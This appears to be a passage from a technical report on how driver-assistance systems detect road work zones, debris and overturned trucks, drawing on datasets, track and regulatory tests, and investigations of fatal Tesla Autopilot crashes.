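General driving datasets contain few labelled work zones, and the labels mostly cover common objects such as cones. The ROADWork dataset (2024) partly fills this gap with more than 7,000 images from US cities and 15 categories of work-zone object. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, point out that ROADWork still contains few unusual layouts. In the part they adapted for German roads, 68% of the labelled objects were cones, because a cone detector had selected many of the images.

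Wullrich and colleagues trained a fast object detector on that material and then on 2,000 images from their own drives in Berlin. With the confidence threshold near zero, it found about 90% of the objects in each class on average, but up to 6% of the detections in some classes were false. Since false detections could make a car brake, they raised the threshold for barriers to 0.75, which increased precision to 99% but reduced recall to 76%. Most of the missed objects were far away and would become easier to detect as the car approached.

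The researchers reviewed about 100,000 frames in which an earlier version had reported roadworks, and added more than 3,200 problematic frames to the training data as examples of scenes without roadworks. This cut false detections by over 80% and misses by 25%.

The car combined its camera with six simple lidars, each with eight rows. The camera identified an object as a barrier, cone or warning panel, and the lidar gave its position. Across eleven real construction sites, the measured corners were on average 32 cm from their true positions. Cones were so small that the lidars detected them only when the car was very close.

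The software also treated the gaps between nearby objects as closed by joining the objects into one area, which an occupancy grid alone does not do. It joined warning panels up to 12 m apart into one construction site, because German crews typically place them 10 m apart. It joined barriers only if they were within 2 m of each other. On curves, however, the software sometimes joined panels on opposite sides of the street, which could make an open road appear closed.

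It tracked objects only within 50 m. Under the earlier assumptions, a car braking hard from about 83 km/h needs that distance to stop, so this version's range would be too short for a fast motorway.

Map data would not have filled the gap. Berlin's official roadworks map omitted two of the construction sites, and none of its entries matched a site's true location. One site that the car detected in November 2024 did not appear on the map until late April 2025.

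### Cameras and lidar on the same objects

Most anomaly datasets contain only images, so they cannot show what lidar would add. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) presents a dataset that includes lidar recordings of debris on real roads. The car carried eight cameras and a lidar with 128 rows. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the researchers placed some objects in a controlled area and came across others during normal driving. The objects include buckets, chairs and surfboards.

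Early lidar methods did badly on STU. The better of two 2025 baselines in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found only 17.7% of the unusual objects. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested the effect of adding cameras to LIDO, a newer lidar network. The table shows the gain from each step, scored on lidar points instead of pixels.

| Input and method | AP | FPR95 |
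|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 2025 baseline | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| Lidar, LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| Lidar, LIDO adapted to STU's ordinary scenes | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| The adapted network with extra layers but no images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| The adapted network with extra layers and eight cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% |

Average precision (AP) rose by about eight points from LIDO to the full system, but images accounted for only about three of them. The rest came from adapting the lidar network and adding layers. Most of the drop in false alarms also came from changes made before camera images were added. With all the cameras blacked out, AP stayed above 33%.

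This suggests that cameras give a modest benefit to a car that already has a good lidar. The comparison did not include a camera-only network, so it doesn't show how cameras alone would do on the same objects. In the earlier occupancy results, the network with lidar clearly beat the best camera-only network on trucks, but only barely on the "others" class.

The best AP for lidar alone on STU, 33%, also can't be compared with a camera's 95% on SegmentMeIfYouCan. The objects differ, and unusual objects account for only about one lidar point in 2,200 on STU, or an average of 45 points per scan. The task in STU is also harder than the one a car faces, because a car could brake for any solid object in the lane without deciding that it is unfamiliar. Most of LIDO's false alarms were points on the road surface, and a simple height check might remove many of them.

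### Overturned trucks and real driving

Few of these datasets contain overturned trucks, partly because of how researchers define an anomaly. Li and colleagues note that researchers mostly look for entirely new classes, which leaves out trucks. STU labels vehicles as expected objects, so flagging an overturned truck as unfamiliar could count as a false alarm. The experiments with rotated objects are closer to the problem, though they mostly used artificial images.

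The datasets are also unsuitable for measuring false braking because far too many of their images contain obstacles. About 92% of the Lost and Found test images have one. At the rate used earlier, one real obstacle every 50,000 km, a camera taking 30 images per second at 110 km/h would record about 49 million images between obstacles. A detector with one false alarm per 100,000 images would probably raise none in a test of 1,203 images, but about 490 on the road for each real obstacle.

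Research networks may do better or worse than the software in cars on sale. Carmakers have far more training data, which should help with rare objects, but their software has to run on the car's own computer. LARAD processes about 14 images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car at 110 km/h travels 2.2 m between images.

Pixel scores also give more weight to late detections. A crate 20 m away covers 25 times as many pixels as the same crate at 100 m, so finding it at 20 m counts for far more in the average. Of these two distances, only 100 m leaves a car travelling at 110 km/h enough room to stop, provided it acts on the detection.

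## Tests of production cars on tracks and closed roads

Track tests cover the whole system, from sensors to brakes, whereas dataset experiments usually test only the software, using recorded images. Track tests need an empty road, a target and a car that may be damaged, so organisers rarely repeat a run often enough to measure how reliably a car avoids an obstacle.

### Dongchedi's motorway test

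In July 2025 the Chinese car site Dongchedi published one of the largest tests of this kind. It closed 15 km of motorway, according to Driving Enthusiast's *EPIC FAIL* (2025), and sent 36 cars towards six staged hazards with driver assistance switched on. Some cars used only cameras, while others also had radar or lidar. The two Teslas used only cameras, and each passed five of the six scenarios. The table is based on Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025).

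| Hazard | Tesla Model 3 | Tesla Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car | Passed | Passed |
| Work zone closing the lane | Passed | Failed |
| Work zone at night, with a parked truck partly in the open lane | Passed | Passed |
| Unlit car standing across two lanes at night | Passed | Passed |
| Car merging aggressively from a slip road | Passed | Passed |
| Boar running across the road | Failed | Passed |

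The Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down fast enough. The Model X was the only car in the test to avoid the boar, but it drove into a well-marked work zone. TechNode (2025) reports that the Chinese version of FSD in the Model 3 was much better than the other systems at detecting a construction barrier and getting around broken-down vehicles.

The next best cars, including the Xpeng G6, BYD Z9GT, Aito M9 and Luxeed R7, passed three scenarios, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*. Luo (2025) reports in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* that fifteen models passed none.

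ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183 runs and 44 passes, a pass rate of 24%. Excluding the two Teslas, the cars passed 34 of 171 runs, or 20%. The figure of "216 crashes" that circulated with the video is wrong. It is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, but some cars dropped out with damage, including a Mercedes C-Class whose radar broke when it hit the boar, and Dongchedi entered only the best car from each brand in some of the harder scenarios.

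Lidar did not prevent some basic failures. A Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of a truck at night, when lidar should have an advantage over cameras. The total of 44 passes includes cars with and without lidar, so it doesn't show the pass rate for either group.

Many cars reacted to the hazard but still crashed. They often swerved towards an occupied lane first, then braked too late. A Xiaomi SU7 indicated that it was braking for the stopped car, briefly stopped slowing, then braked again but still hit it. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars had been following the vehicle ahead too closely. Better distance measurement alone would not correct any of these errors.

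The test is good evidence that a camera-only car can handle such hazards and that lidar does not guarantee success. It is much weaker evidence about how the sensors compare, because Tesla's software and training data also differ from those of its rivals. A better comparison would test the same car with its lidar on and then off. None of the six hazards was an overturned vehicle or fallen cargo, and there was no heavy rain or fog.

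Elon Musk said that Tesla had no local training data because Chinese law restricts data exports, and that it was adding data from its simulator and test tracks "to achieve 6/6". If Tesla trains on the same six hazards, its score in a repeat of the test will be a weaker measure of how its cars handle unfamiliar hazards.

### One run for each hazard

Dongchedi tested each car once in each scenario, and the Teslas passed ten of their twelve runs. A 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would be about 52% to 98% if the runs were equivalent and independent, which they were not.

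Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. A car with a 20% chance of passing each scenario would pass at least five of six only about once in 600 attempts. But one run isn't enough to establish which hazards a particular car can handle. If a Model X avoided work zones 80% of the time, it would fail one test in five. Results also varied within other brands. The Aito M7 passed the parked-truck scenario, but the more expensive M9, which has Aito's most sophisticated system, failed it.

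Some bloggers also objected to the test conditions, saying that Dongchedi had adjusted the speed and following distance for different models, according to ChinaEVHome. Such differences could easily change the result. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 69 m to stop under hard braking. A car travelling at 110 km/h with the same 69 m available would hit the obstacle at about 49 km/h.

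Others alleged that testers had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors, and complained that the process was not fully transparent. Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standard conditions and that the results applied only to those scenarios. Luo reports that the state broadcaster CCTV first presented the test as a joint project but later removed its name from its post.

Carmakers mostly avoided arguing about the details. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that HIMA, Huawei's alliance of car brands, declined to comment, and that NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto had not responded publicly. Tesla vice president Grace Tao said the test was meant to remind drivers to watch the road, not to rank cars. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, a brand that took no part, saw an industry-wide weakness in recognising non-standard obstacles and called for mandatory national standards.

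Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* covers Dongchedi's second test, which took place on city streets. Its nine scenarios differed from those in the first test, but the results still provide a check on the ranking. The 26 cars passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. The Model X again did best, passing eight of nine. The Model 3 passed only five, while GAC Toyota's bZ3X passed seven.

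### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, tested whether a picture could fool a Tesla by driving his own Model Y at a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla drove through the wall, but a Lexus RX prototype with lidar detected it and stopped, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. The radio station 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025) gives the Tesla's speed as 40 mph (64 km/h).

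The wall was one of six tests. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* lists the others as simulations of a child standing in the road, a child running into it, heavy fog, heavy rain and blinding lights. Tangermann writes in Futurism that the Tesla also failed in the simulated rain and fog, while the Lexus passed every test.

The video started an argument about which Tesla function was active. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) notes that Rober used the older Autopilot, not FSD. In a note added to its story, InsideEVs lists three further objections: Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, Rober used several takes, and the lidar maker Luminar promoted the video. Luminar had also helped with the lidar car. If Autopilot was off when the car reached the wall, the run is weak evidence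 about Autopilot, but it would still count against Tesla's emergency braking, which normally stays active when a person is driving.

Lidar can easily measure the distance to the wall because its pulses return from the foam whatever the picture shows. Camera software has to detect that the scene changes incorrectly as the car approaches. Between 60 m and 40 m from the wall, everything in the picture grows by 50% in the camera's view, whereas a real tree initially 300 m away would grow by only 7%. Software that compares successive video frames could use that difference, but it would have to learn to do so, and ordinary driving recordings contain no painted walls. The picture also hides the edge where the wall meets the road, a cue that the depth network MonoDepth relied on in the experiments described earlier.

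A Tesla owner repeated the test within days. The car hit the wall in some runs but not in others, and Carscoops attributes the difference to newer versions of FSD. That suggests the first result reflected a limit of the older software more than a permanent limit of cameras. The repeat was also informal, and a few runs by one owner can't establish how often the newer versions would stop.

The painted-wall test shows that a system can treat a solid surface as open road when the two look alike on camera. An overturned white trailer against a bright sky poses a milder version of the same problem. Because a painted wall is a deliberate deception, the test does not measure how often a camera-only car misses obstacles that occur on roads.

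Rober's fog test is closer to real driving, but its result may seem surprising, since fog weakens lidar more than it weakens a camera. The short distance probably explains it. A car needs only about 32 m to stop hard from 64 km/h. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, roughly 2% of the laser light would make it to an object at that distance and back. But without fog, an object at 32 m returns about 60 times as much light as the same object at 250 m. A lidar that can detect the object at 250 m in clear air would therefore receive just enough light to detect it at 32 m in the fog. At motorway speed, the car would need to detect the object from much farther away, and the advantage could disappear.

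### Official tests in the United States and Europe

Official test programmes use fixed procedures and standard targets, so their results are easier to compare than those from videos. But most of the targets represent ordinary road users.

In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the Tesla Model Y was the first model to pass its new driver assistance benchmark. The pass applies to 2026 cars built on or after 12 November 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* lists four new tests: automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. The car also passed the four older tests, which cover forward collision warning, lane departure warning, crash imminent braking (which brakes for the driver) and dynamic brake support (which adds force when the driver brakes too gently).

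None of the eight tests includes a barricade, debris or an overturned vehicle. They cover warnings and brief interventions, so they don't measure how well Autopilot or FSD drives for long periods. The pass shows that a camera-only car can meet the agency's standard for common dangers, including pedestrians. Being the first model to pass doesn't mean that others had failed.

Euro NCAP rates Level 2 systems under its current *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which uses standard dummies of a car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist and a pedestrian. The test car approaches a stationary car from behind, on a straight road and in a curve, and also encounters moving and braking cars. In another test, much like Dongchedi's first scenario, a vehicle ahead pulls out of the lane and reveals a stationary one. The protocol includes no barricades, debris or overturned vehicles.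 Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), which covers emergency braking, also focuses on cars, two-wheelers, pedestrians and cyclists.

The overall grade also depends on much more than avoiding obstacles. A system can earn up to 200 points, of which 25 are for avoiding collisions with cars, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians in the safety backup tests, and 45 are for how smoothly and safely the cruise control handles traffic and road features. The system's name is worth up to 10 points, but a name containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none. Euro NCAP criticised Tesla on this point when it tested nine cars in 2025. Its technical manager, Adriano Palao, says in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* that the Autopilot name and marketing mislead consumers. A low grade can therefore reflect poor driver monitoring or marketing, even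 if the car brakes well.

In one part of the protocol, testers cover each sensor in turn, then repeat the test with half of each camera's or lidar's view covered. To earn most of the points, a system already driving must switch itself off within two minutes. At 110 km/h, a car travels 3.7 km in that time. The maker can instead declare that the system works equally well without the sensor, which testers check by repeating a braking or steering test. A car with radar might qualify that way with a blocked camera, as might a car with several forward cameras if one is covered. The procedure tests how a system responds to a blocked lens but doesn't reproduce glare or fog, which degrade the image gradually.

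Southeast Asia's crash-test programme, ASEAN NCAP, goes further in its written protocol. The *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* (2026) has separate tests for encounters with obstacles and with road infrastructure.

### China's tests with an overturned vehicle, cones and a box

China has included these obstacles in its rules for driver assistance systems. Regulators tightened their scrutiny of the systems after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 in March 2025. Li (2026) reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* that a mandatory safety standard followed in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

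The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2025 consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* ("safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems"), sets out the tests in detail. The final standard may differ. A version from April 2026 still covered steering around obstacles into another lane, according to Gasgoo.

In one of the draft's tests, a vehicle lies on its side across the lane with its roof towards the approaching car, the same view the Tesla had in the Taiwan crash. The test car starts at least 200 m away and drives at the highest speed its driver can set. It passes if the system stays active and the car avoids a collision, even with help from automatic emergency braking. For passenger cars, the run ends if the car has neither slowed nor steered by one second before impact. If the system works at night, testers repeat the run in the dark.

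The target can be any ordinary production vehicle, or a dummy that resembles one to the sensors. A tester could therefore use a passenger car, whose roof usually has windows and pillars around it. A system that passes with a car might still miss the large, blank roof of a truck.

Another test places a brown cardboard box, 50 cm on each side, in the middle of the lane. The car must avoid it or slow to a safe impact speed. If the top speed is 120 km/h, the car needs about 96 m to stop under hard braking. At that distance, the box is about 7 pixels wide in the older Tesla camera from the earlier example and 16 at AI4 resolution. A lidar with points 0.1° apart would put about nine points on it. Both sensors can register debris of this size at that distance, but they capture little detail.

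In the work-zone test, signs warn of roadworks and fewer lanes, and then a row of cones closes the road ahead. The car must not hit the cones. Testers do a preliminary run to measure how much the car slows for the signs, and they use the resulting speed for the real run. A system that reads the signs and slows down therefore gets an easier test, which seems sensible, since a good driver would also slow down.

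The table compares the targets in the three sets of rules.

| Rules | Ordinary road users | Lane closure | Overturned vehicle | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA benchmark | Yes | No | No | No |
| Euro NCAP assisted driving | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chinese draft, advanced systems | Yes | Row of cones | Yes, day and night | Cardboard box |

The draft applies these three obstacle tests only to its most advanced category and exempts systems that just keep the lane or change lanes at the driver's request. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new Chinese passenger cars have combined driver assistance and just over 30% have navigation-guided systems. If the final standard keeps the exemption, more than half of the new cars with driver assistance might never be tested with an overturned vehicle. The exempt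 systems would include the kind of basic lane-keeping and cruise system involved in the Taiwan crash, if Autopilot was on.

The draft also includes a test of whether a system notices bad weather. The maker declares the lowest visibility at which the system works, and the car then drives into thicker fog. If the maker declares 200 m, for example, testers use 150 m. When a system detects that it has exceeded its limits, it must warn the driver to take control immediately. This addresses NHTSA's concern that FSD may fail to recognise poor visibility. However, there is no obstacle in the fog, so the test does not measure how far away the car could detect one.

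False braking gets less attention. Under the draft, a system should not brake hard without reason, but none of the motorway track tests includes a harmless lookalike, such as a shadow or an overhead sign. A manufacturer could therefore pass the obstacle tests by lowering the braking threshold, and the extra false braking would appear only on public roads. The draft also requires road tests, but these are short compared with the 50,000 km assumed earlier between real obstacles.

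Each track test consists of one run. A system that avoids each obstacle 90% of the time would have a 53% chance of passing all six runs, three by day and three at night. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would have a 12% chance. The tests can therefore identify poor systems, but a system that passes may still fail alarmingly often for motorway use. Testers would need about 300 successful runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system avoids an overturned vehicle at least 99% of the time.

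Makers also know the obstacles in advance, so they can record thousands of examples of a brown box or a car on its side and train their networks on them. The improvement may not carry over well to other objects. In experiments by Alcorn and colleagues, training on difficult poses helped much less with new objects from the same classes than with the objects used in training. Testers could check whether a system handles more than the expected obstacles by changing the colour, angle or type of vehicle without telling the maker beforehand.

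## Crashes into overturned and crossing trucks

Evidence from crashes on public roads depends on what the car recorded and who could read the data. US investigators have published findings on two Tesla crashes into upright trucks crossing a highway. The evidence on overturned trucks is more limited and comes mostly from a driver's statement, traffic-camera video and data that journalists obtained.

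### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total and displayed seven messages to hold the wheel. The driver neither braked nor steered before the impact.

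The driver had time to see the truck and respond. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 119 km/h, a car covers 232 m in seven seconds. Under the earlier assumptions, it needs 95 m to stop with hard braking and 199 m with gentle braking.

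The car carried one forward camera, a forward radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors. Its log contained no sign that the system had detected the truck as either a moving vehicle or a stationary object. Forward collision warning and emergency braking were both enabled, but neither activated.

According to NHTSA, emergency braking in this car required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software, which ran on a chip from the supplier Mobileye, classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer would not count as a true target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A truck crossing at right angles moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so its closing speed is the car's own speed, as it is for a bridge or a sign. Tesla's cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera detected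 but could not classify as a vehicle, but the NTSB notes that the radar had to detect the object too.

Another explanation, which Tesla offered soon after the crash, is that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. This is plausible because the sun was high and behind the car, so it would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car. A witness said glare was not a problem, but contrast can be low without glare. Nobody can check what the camera recorded, because the images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. Even a sharper image might not have helped if the software mainly recognised vehicles from behind.

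Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none reported that any of its emergency braking systems through model year 2016 was designed to brake for crossing vehicles. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing or turning across the road.

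The two agencies reached different conclusions. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect because the system had performed as designed. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and added that Autopilot's design had let the car driver disengage for long periods. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, where trucks don't turn across traffic. This highway had ordinary junctions, yet the car would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

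### Delray Beach, Florida, 2019

Tesla did not adopt that restriction, and a very similar crash followed. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, about half an hour before sunrise, a 2018 Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h) on a highway in Delray Beach. A truck slowed for a stop sign, rolled past it and crossed in front of the car, which ran under the trailer. The car's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that he took no evasive action. The car's data indicate that he switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact and that the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. The car had newer hardware than the one in Williston, with three forward cameras as well as a radar.

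A crossing truck is a hard case even for a system that recognises it, because it can leave little time to brake. The truck was moving at about 11 mph (18 km/h), and the car hit it just behind the middle of the trailer. If that point was 14 m from the front of the truck, as it was in Williston, the front had crossed the car's path only 2.8 seconds earlier, when the car was 87 m away. Stopping hard from 69 mph takes 83 m. A system that waited for the truck to enter the lane would have had almost no margin, so it needed to predict the truck's path, which isn't necessary with an overturned truck.

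The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also faulted Tesla for not limiting where drivers could use the system, and NHTSA for not developing a way to verify such limits. Blumberg (2025) reported in *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* that Tesla had settled the lawsuit over the death. The terms are confidential, according to Sri's *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*, and because of the settlement, no jury weighed the competing explanations.

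### Taiwan, 2020

Limiting Autopilot to motorways would have prevented its use in both Florida crashes, but not in the Taiwan crash of 1 June 2020, when a Model 3 travelling at about 110 km/h in daylight hit the roof of an overturned truck on a motorway. The Drive reports that the driver described braking hard once he noticed the truck, and that traffic-camera video shows smoke coming from the tyres about two seconds before the impact. If the car decelerated at 7 m/s², two seconds of braking would have covered 47 m and cut its speed to about 60 km/h, while a full stop would have taken 67 m. By this estimate, the car would have stopped short of the truck if braking had begun two-thirds of a second earlier, so the system did not need to detect the truck at long range to prevent the crash.

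The truck's driver was standing about 30 m in front of it to warn traffic. By the same figures, the car began braking only 17 m before reaching him.

The evidence that Autopilot was on is much weaker than in Florida. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 218* describes the car only as "reportedly" operating on Autopilot, and the published accounts rely on the driver rather than on data from the car. A driver who has just hit a large truck in daylight has a reason to blame the software, but he also admitted that he had expected the car to slow down by itself, which does little to excuse him. If Autopilot was off, the crash is evidence only about Tesla's emergency braking.

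### Fontana, California, 2021

At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson was driving to work in his Model 3 when he hit an overturned semi-truck on a freeway in Fontana. He died, and his car also injured a man who had stopped to help the truck's driver. The California Highway Patrol first said that Autopilot was on, then said a day later that it had not made a final determination. Data that Tesla reported to NHTSA indicate that a driver assistance system was in use.

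Most of the public detail comes from a Wall Street Journal video, which the language-learning site VoiceTube has transcribed. The Journal obtained footage and partial data from the crash and asked experts to analyse them. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Autopilot Still Sucks Because Elon Only Wants To Use Cameras* identifies one of the experts as Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Koopman, Tesla had not trained the system on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so it could not identify the object. A person would have seen that something big was in the road, but a trained model may fail on anything for which it has few examples. Some of the truck's lights were still showing, though in unusual positions.

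This fits the experiments in which Alcorn and colleagues rotated familiar vehicles. But Koopman was interpreting footage and partial data. The software's record of how it classified the truck would be direct evidence. Darkness is another possible explanation, since even an upright trailer without working lights might have been hard to detect.

Tesla replied that Hendrickson had received 19 warnings to keep his hands on the wheel and that the car had begun braking before the impact. If it had, the system eventually detected an obstacle, even if it could not identify it. How much the braking helped depends on when it started, which the Journal's video doesn't specify. Half a second of hard braking from 110 km/h would only slow the car to 97 km/h.

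The 19 warnings support both sides of the argument. They suggest that Hendrickson often took his hands off the wheel, or held it too lightly for the sensor to register, but also that Autopilot remained available after repeated signs of inattention. Since September 2016, Tesla's software had locked out drivers who failed to respond adequately, so he had probably touched the wheel after most of the warnings, though that would not prove he was watching the road. The NTSB had noted in its Williston report that driving is mainly a visual task and that a hand on the wheel is a poor measure of attention.

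Hendrickson's widow, Janelle, sued Tesla, and the case was due to go to trial in 2025. When the Journal made its video, her lawyers had been waiting more than a year for data from the car, which Tesla said it was still gathering.

### The pickup near Los Angeles, 2021

The Journal also obtained raw data from another Tesla that crashed on Autopilot near Los Angeles in 2021. The data, which an anonymous hacker had extracted from the car's internal computer, were far more detailed than the records Tesla normally gives owners. When a crashed pickup truck came into view on the road ahead, one camera registered it but another did not, according to the transcript on VoiceTube. The system still failed to recognise the pickup as the car got closer, and the car hit it at full speed.

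Some disagreement between cameras is normal at long range. Tesla's three forward cameras have different fields of view, so a distant object may be clear in one image and only a few pixels wide in another. This is a less convincing explanation for disagreement at short range, where all three should have a good view of a pickup.

John Bernal, who used to label training images for Tesla, gave the Journal another possible reason. He said the cameras were not calibrated properly, so a truck that appeared in the right place in one camera could appear six feet nearer or farther away in another, or five feet above the road. A six-foot (1.8 m) error in distance would barely affect braking, but errors like these could prevent the software from matching two images of the same object, and a truck that seems to float might resemble an overhead sign. Bernal was describing his labelling work in general,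 not this crash, and Tesla had fired him in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures.

### Did radar make a difference?

The Journal presents these crashes as evidence that Tesla endangers the public by relying so heavily on cameras. Most of the cars had radar, although many readers take the Journal to mean that a lack of radar caused the crashes.

| Crash | Forward radar | Evidence that Autopilot was on | Braking before impact |
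|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Yes | Data from the car | None |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Yes | Data from the car | None |
| Taiwan, 2020 | Yes | Driver's statement | About two seconds, by the driver |
| Fontana, 2021 | Almost certainly | Data reported by Tesla | Some, according to Tesla |
| Los Angeles area, 2021 | Unclear | Data from the car | None |

Tesla delivered its first Model 3s without radar in the month of Hendrickson's crash, and he was already commuting regularly in his car, so it was almost certainly an older one with radar. The Journal's video doesn't give the month of the pickup crash or the age of the car.

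In Williston, the rule that both sensors had to agree largely cancelled the benefit of having radar. If a camera recognises the side of a trailer 10% of the time and a radar detects it 90% of the time, a car that requires both will brake at most 10% of the time. Radar then helps prevent false braking but can't make up for anything the camera misses. Removing the radar could even make the car brake for more real obstacles, but it would also cause more false braking.

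The agreement rule explains the later crashes less well, because Tesla changed how it combined the sensors in September 2016 and has not published the exact rule. Those cars probably still discounted many radar echoes from stationary objects, so braking depended more on the camera recognizing the obstacle, which is hard with an overturned truck.

Upright trucks can be hit too. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that at around 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at 70 mph. The truck was parked across the lanes of a California freeway, upright and with its lights on. The Tesla's driver died. Cars of that generation had one forward camera and a radar, and the system apparently failed just because the truck was stationary and sideways.

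These crashes show that conventional radar, used the way Tesla used it, was not enough to prevent them. They don't prove that the radar was useless. If 100 cars with radar approached overturned trucks and the radar prevented 90 collisions, the other ten would still produce crash reports, all involving cars with radar, while the 90 prevented collisions would mostly go unrecorded. Measuring the radar's benefit would require comparing crash rates for similar cars with and without it in similar encounters.

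### After Tesla removed the radar

A later crash in Virginia is better evidence about cameras alone. On the evening of 19 July 2023, a Model Y ran under a trailer that was pulling out of a truck stop near Opal, and the driver, Pablo Teodoro, died. It was the third death since 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot went under a crossing trailer, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent. By then Tesla had stopped fitting radar to new Model Ys and was switching older cars to cameras alone, so this car very probably wasn't using radar.

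The sheriff's office found from the car's event data recorder that Autopilot was in use and that the car was travelling at 70 mph in a 45 mph zone, Newsday reports. The recorder also showed braking one second before the impact, which slowed the car only a little, according to The Trucker. The sheriff's office found that the system had detected an obstacle and warned Teodoro to take control, and that he would have had time to avoid the collision if he had been driving at the speed limit. Under the earlier assumptions, a car braking hard takes about 86 m to stop from 70 mph and 39 m from 45 mph.

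The car in the Williston crash had radar and gave no warning. The Virginia car did slightly better without radar, but its software was seven years newer and the crash was still fatal. The Virginia crash is one case, and the obstacle was an upright truck.

Before dawn on 7 July 2022, a Model Y on Autopilot in Riverside, California, hit a motorcycle that was already lying on its side. The California Highway Patrol found that the rider had struck the dividing wall and fallen off, and that the Tesla hit the motorcycle but not the rider. The car may have had a working radar, depending on when Tesla built it. A motorcycle on its side is low and narrow, so its size may have mattered as much as its unusual position.

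The best evidence on how radar-free Teslas handle a large stationary vehicle is still the Dongchedi test, in which a Model 3 and a Model X each avoided an unlit car standing across two lanes at night. Each Tesla had only one attempt, and the car in the road was upright.

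## Crashes into barricades, lane closures and debris

The trucks in these crashes were large and solid, and any driver who saw one would have known to stop. Barricades and cones are smaller, and a car can often fit between them. A driver assistance system has to detect them and determine that the lane beyond them is closed.

### How a crew closes a lane

Road crews use cones, boards, plastic posts, water-filled barriers and concrete blocks, and most are thin or low. The car in the earlier example needs 82 m to stop from 110 km/h under hard braking. At that distance, a post 10 cm wide spans about 2 pixels in the older Tesla camera and 4 at AI4 resolution, while the trailer spans 42 and 95 pixels, respectively. A lidar with points 0.1° apart leaves 14 cm between pulses at 82 m, so it would miss the post in about three scans out of ten.

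Painted lines are also misleading at a closure. NHTSA (2026) describes FSD as projecting a path from traffic control devices, vehicles, pedestrians and the roadway itself. On most roads these all indicate the same path, but at a closure the system has to follow cones that lead sideways while the old lines continue straight. It has far less training for this because general driving datasets contain few labelled work zones.

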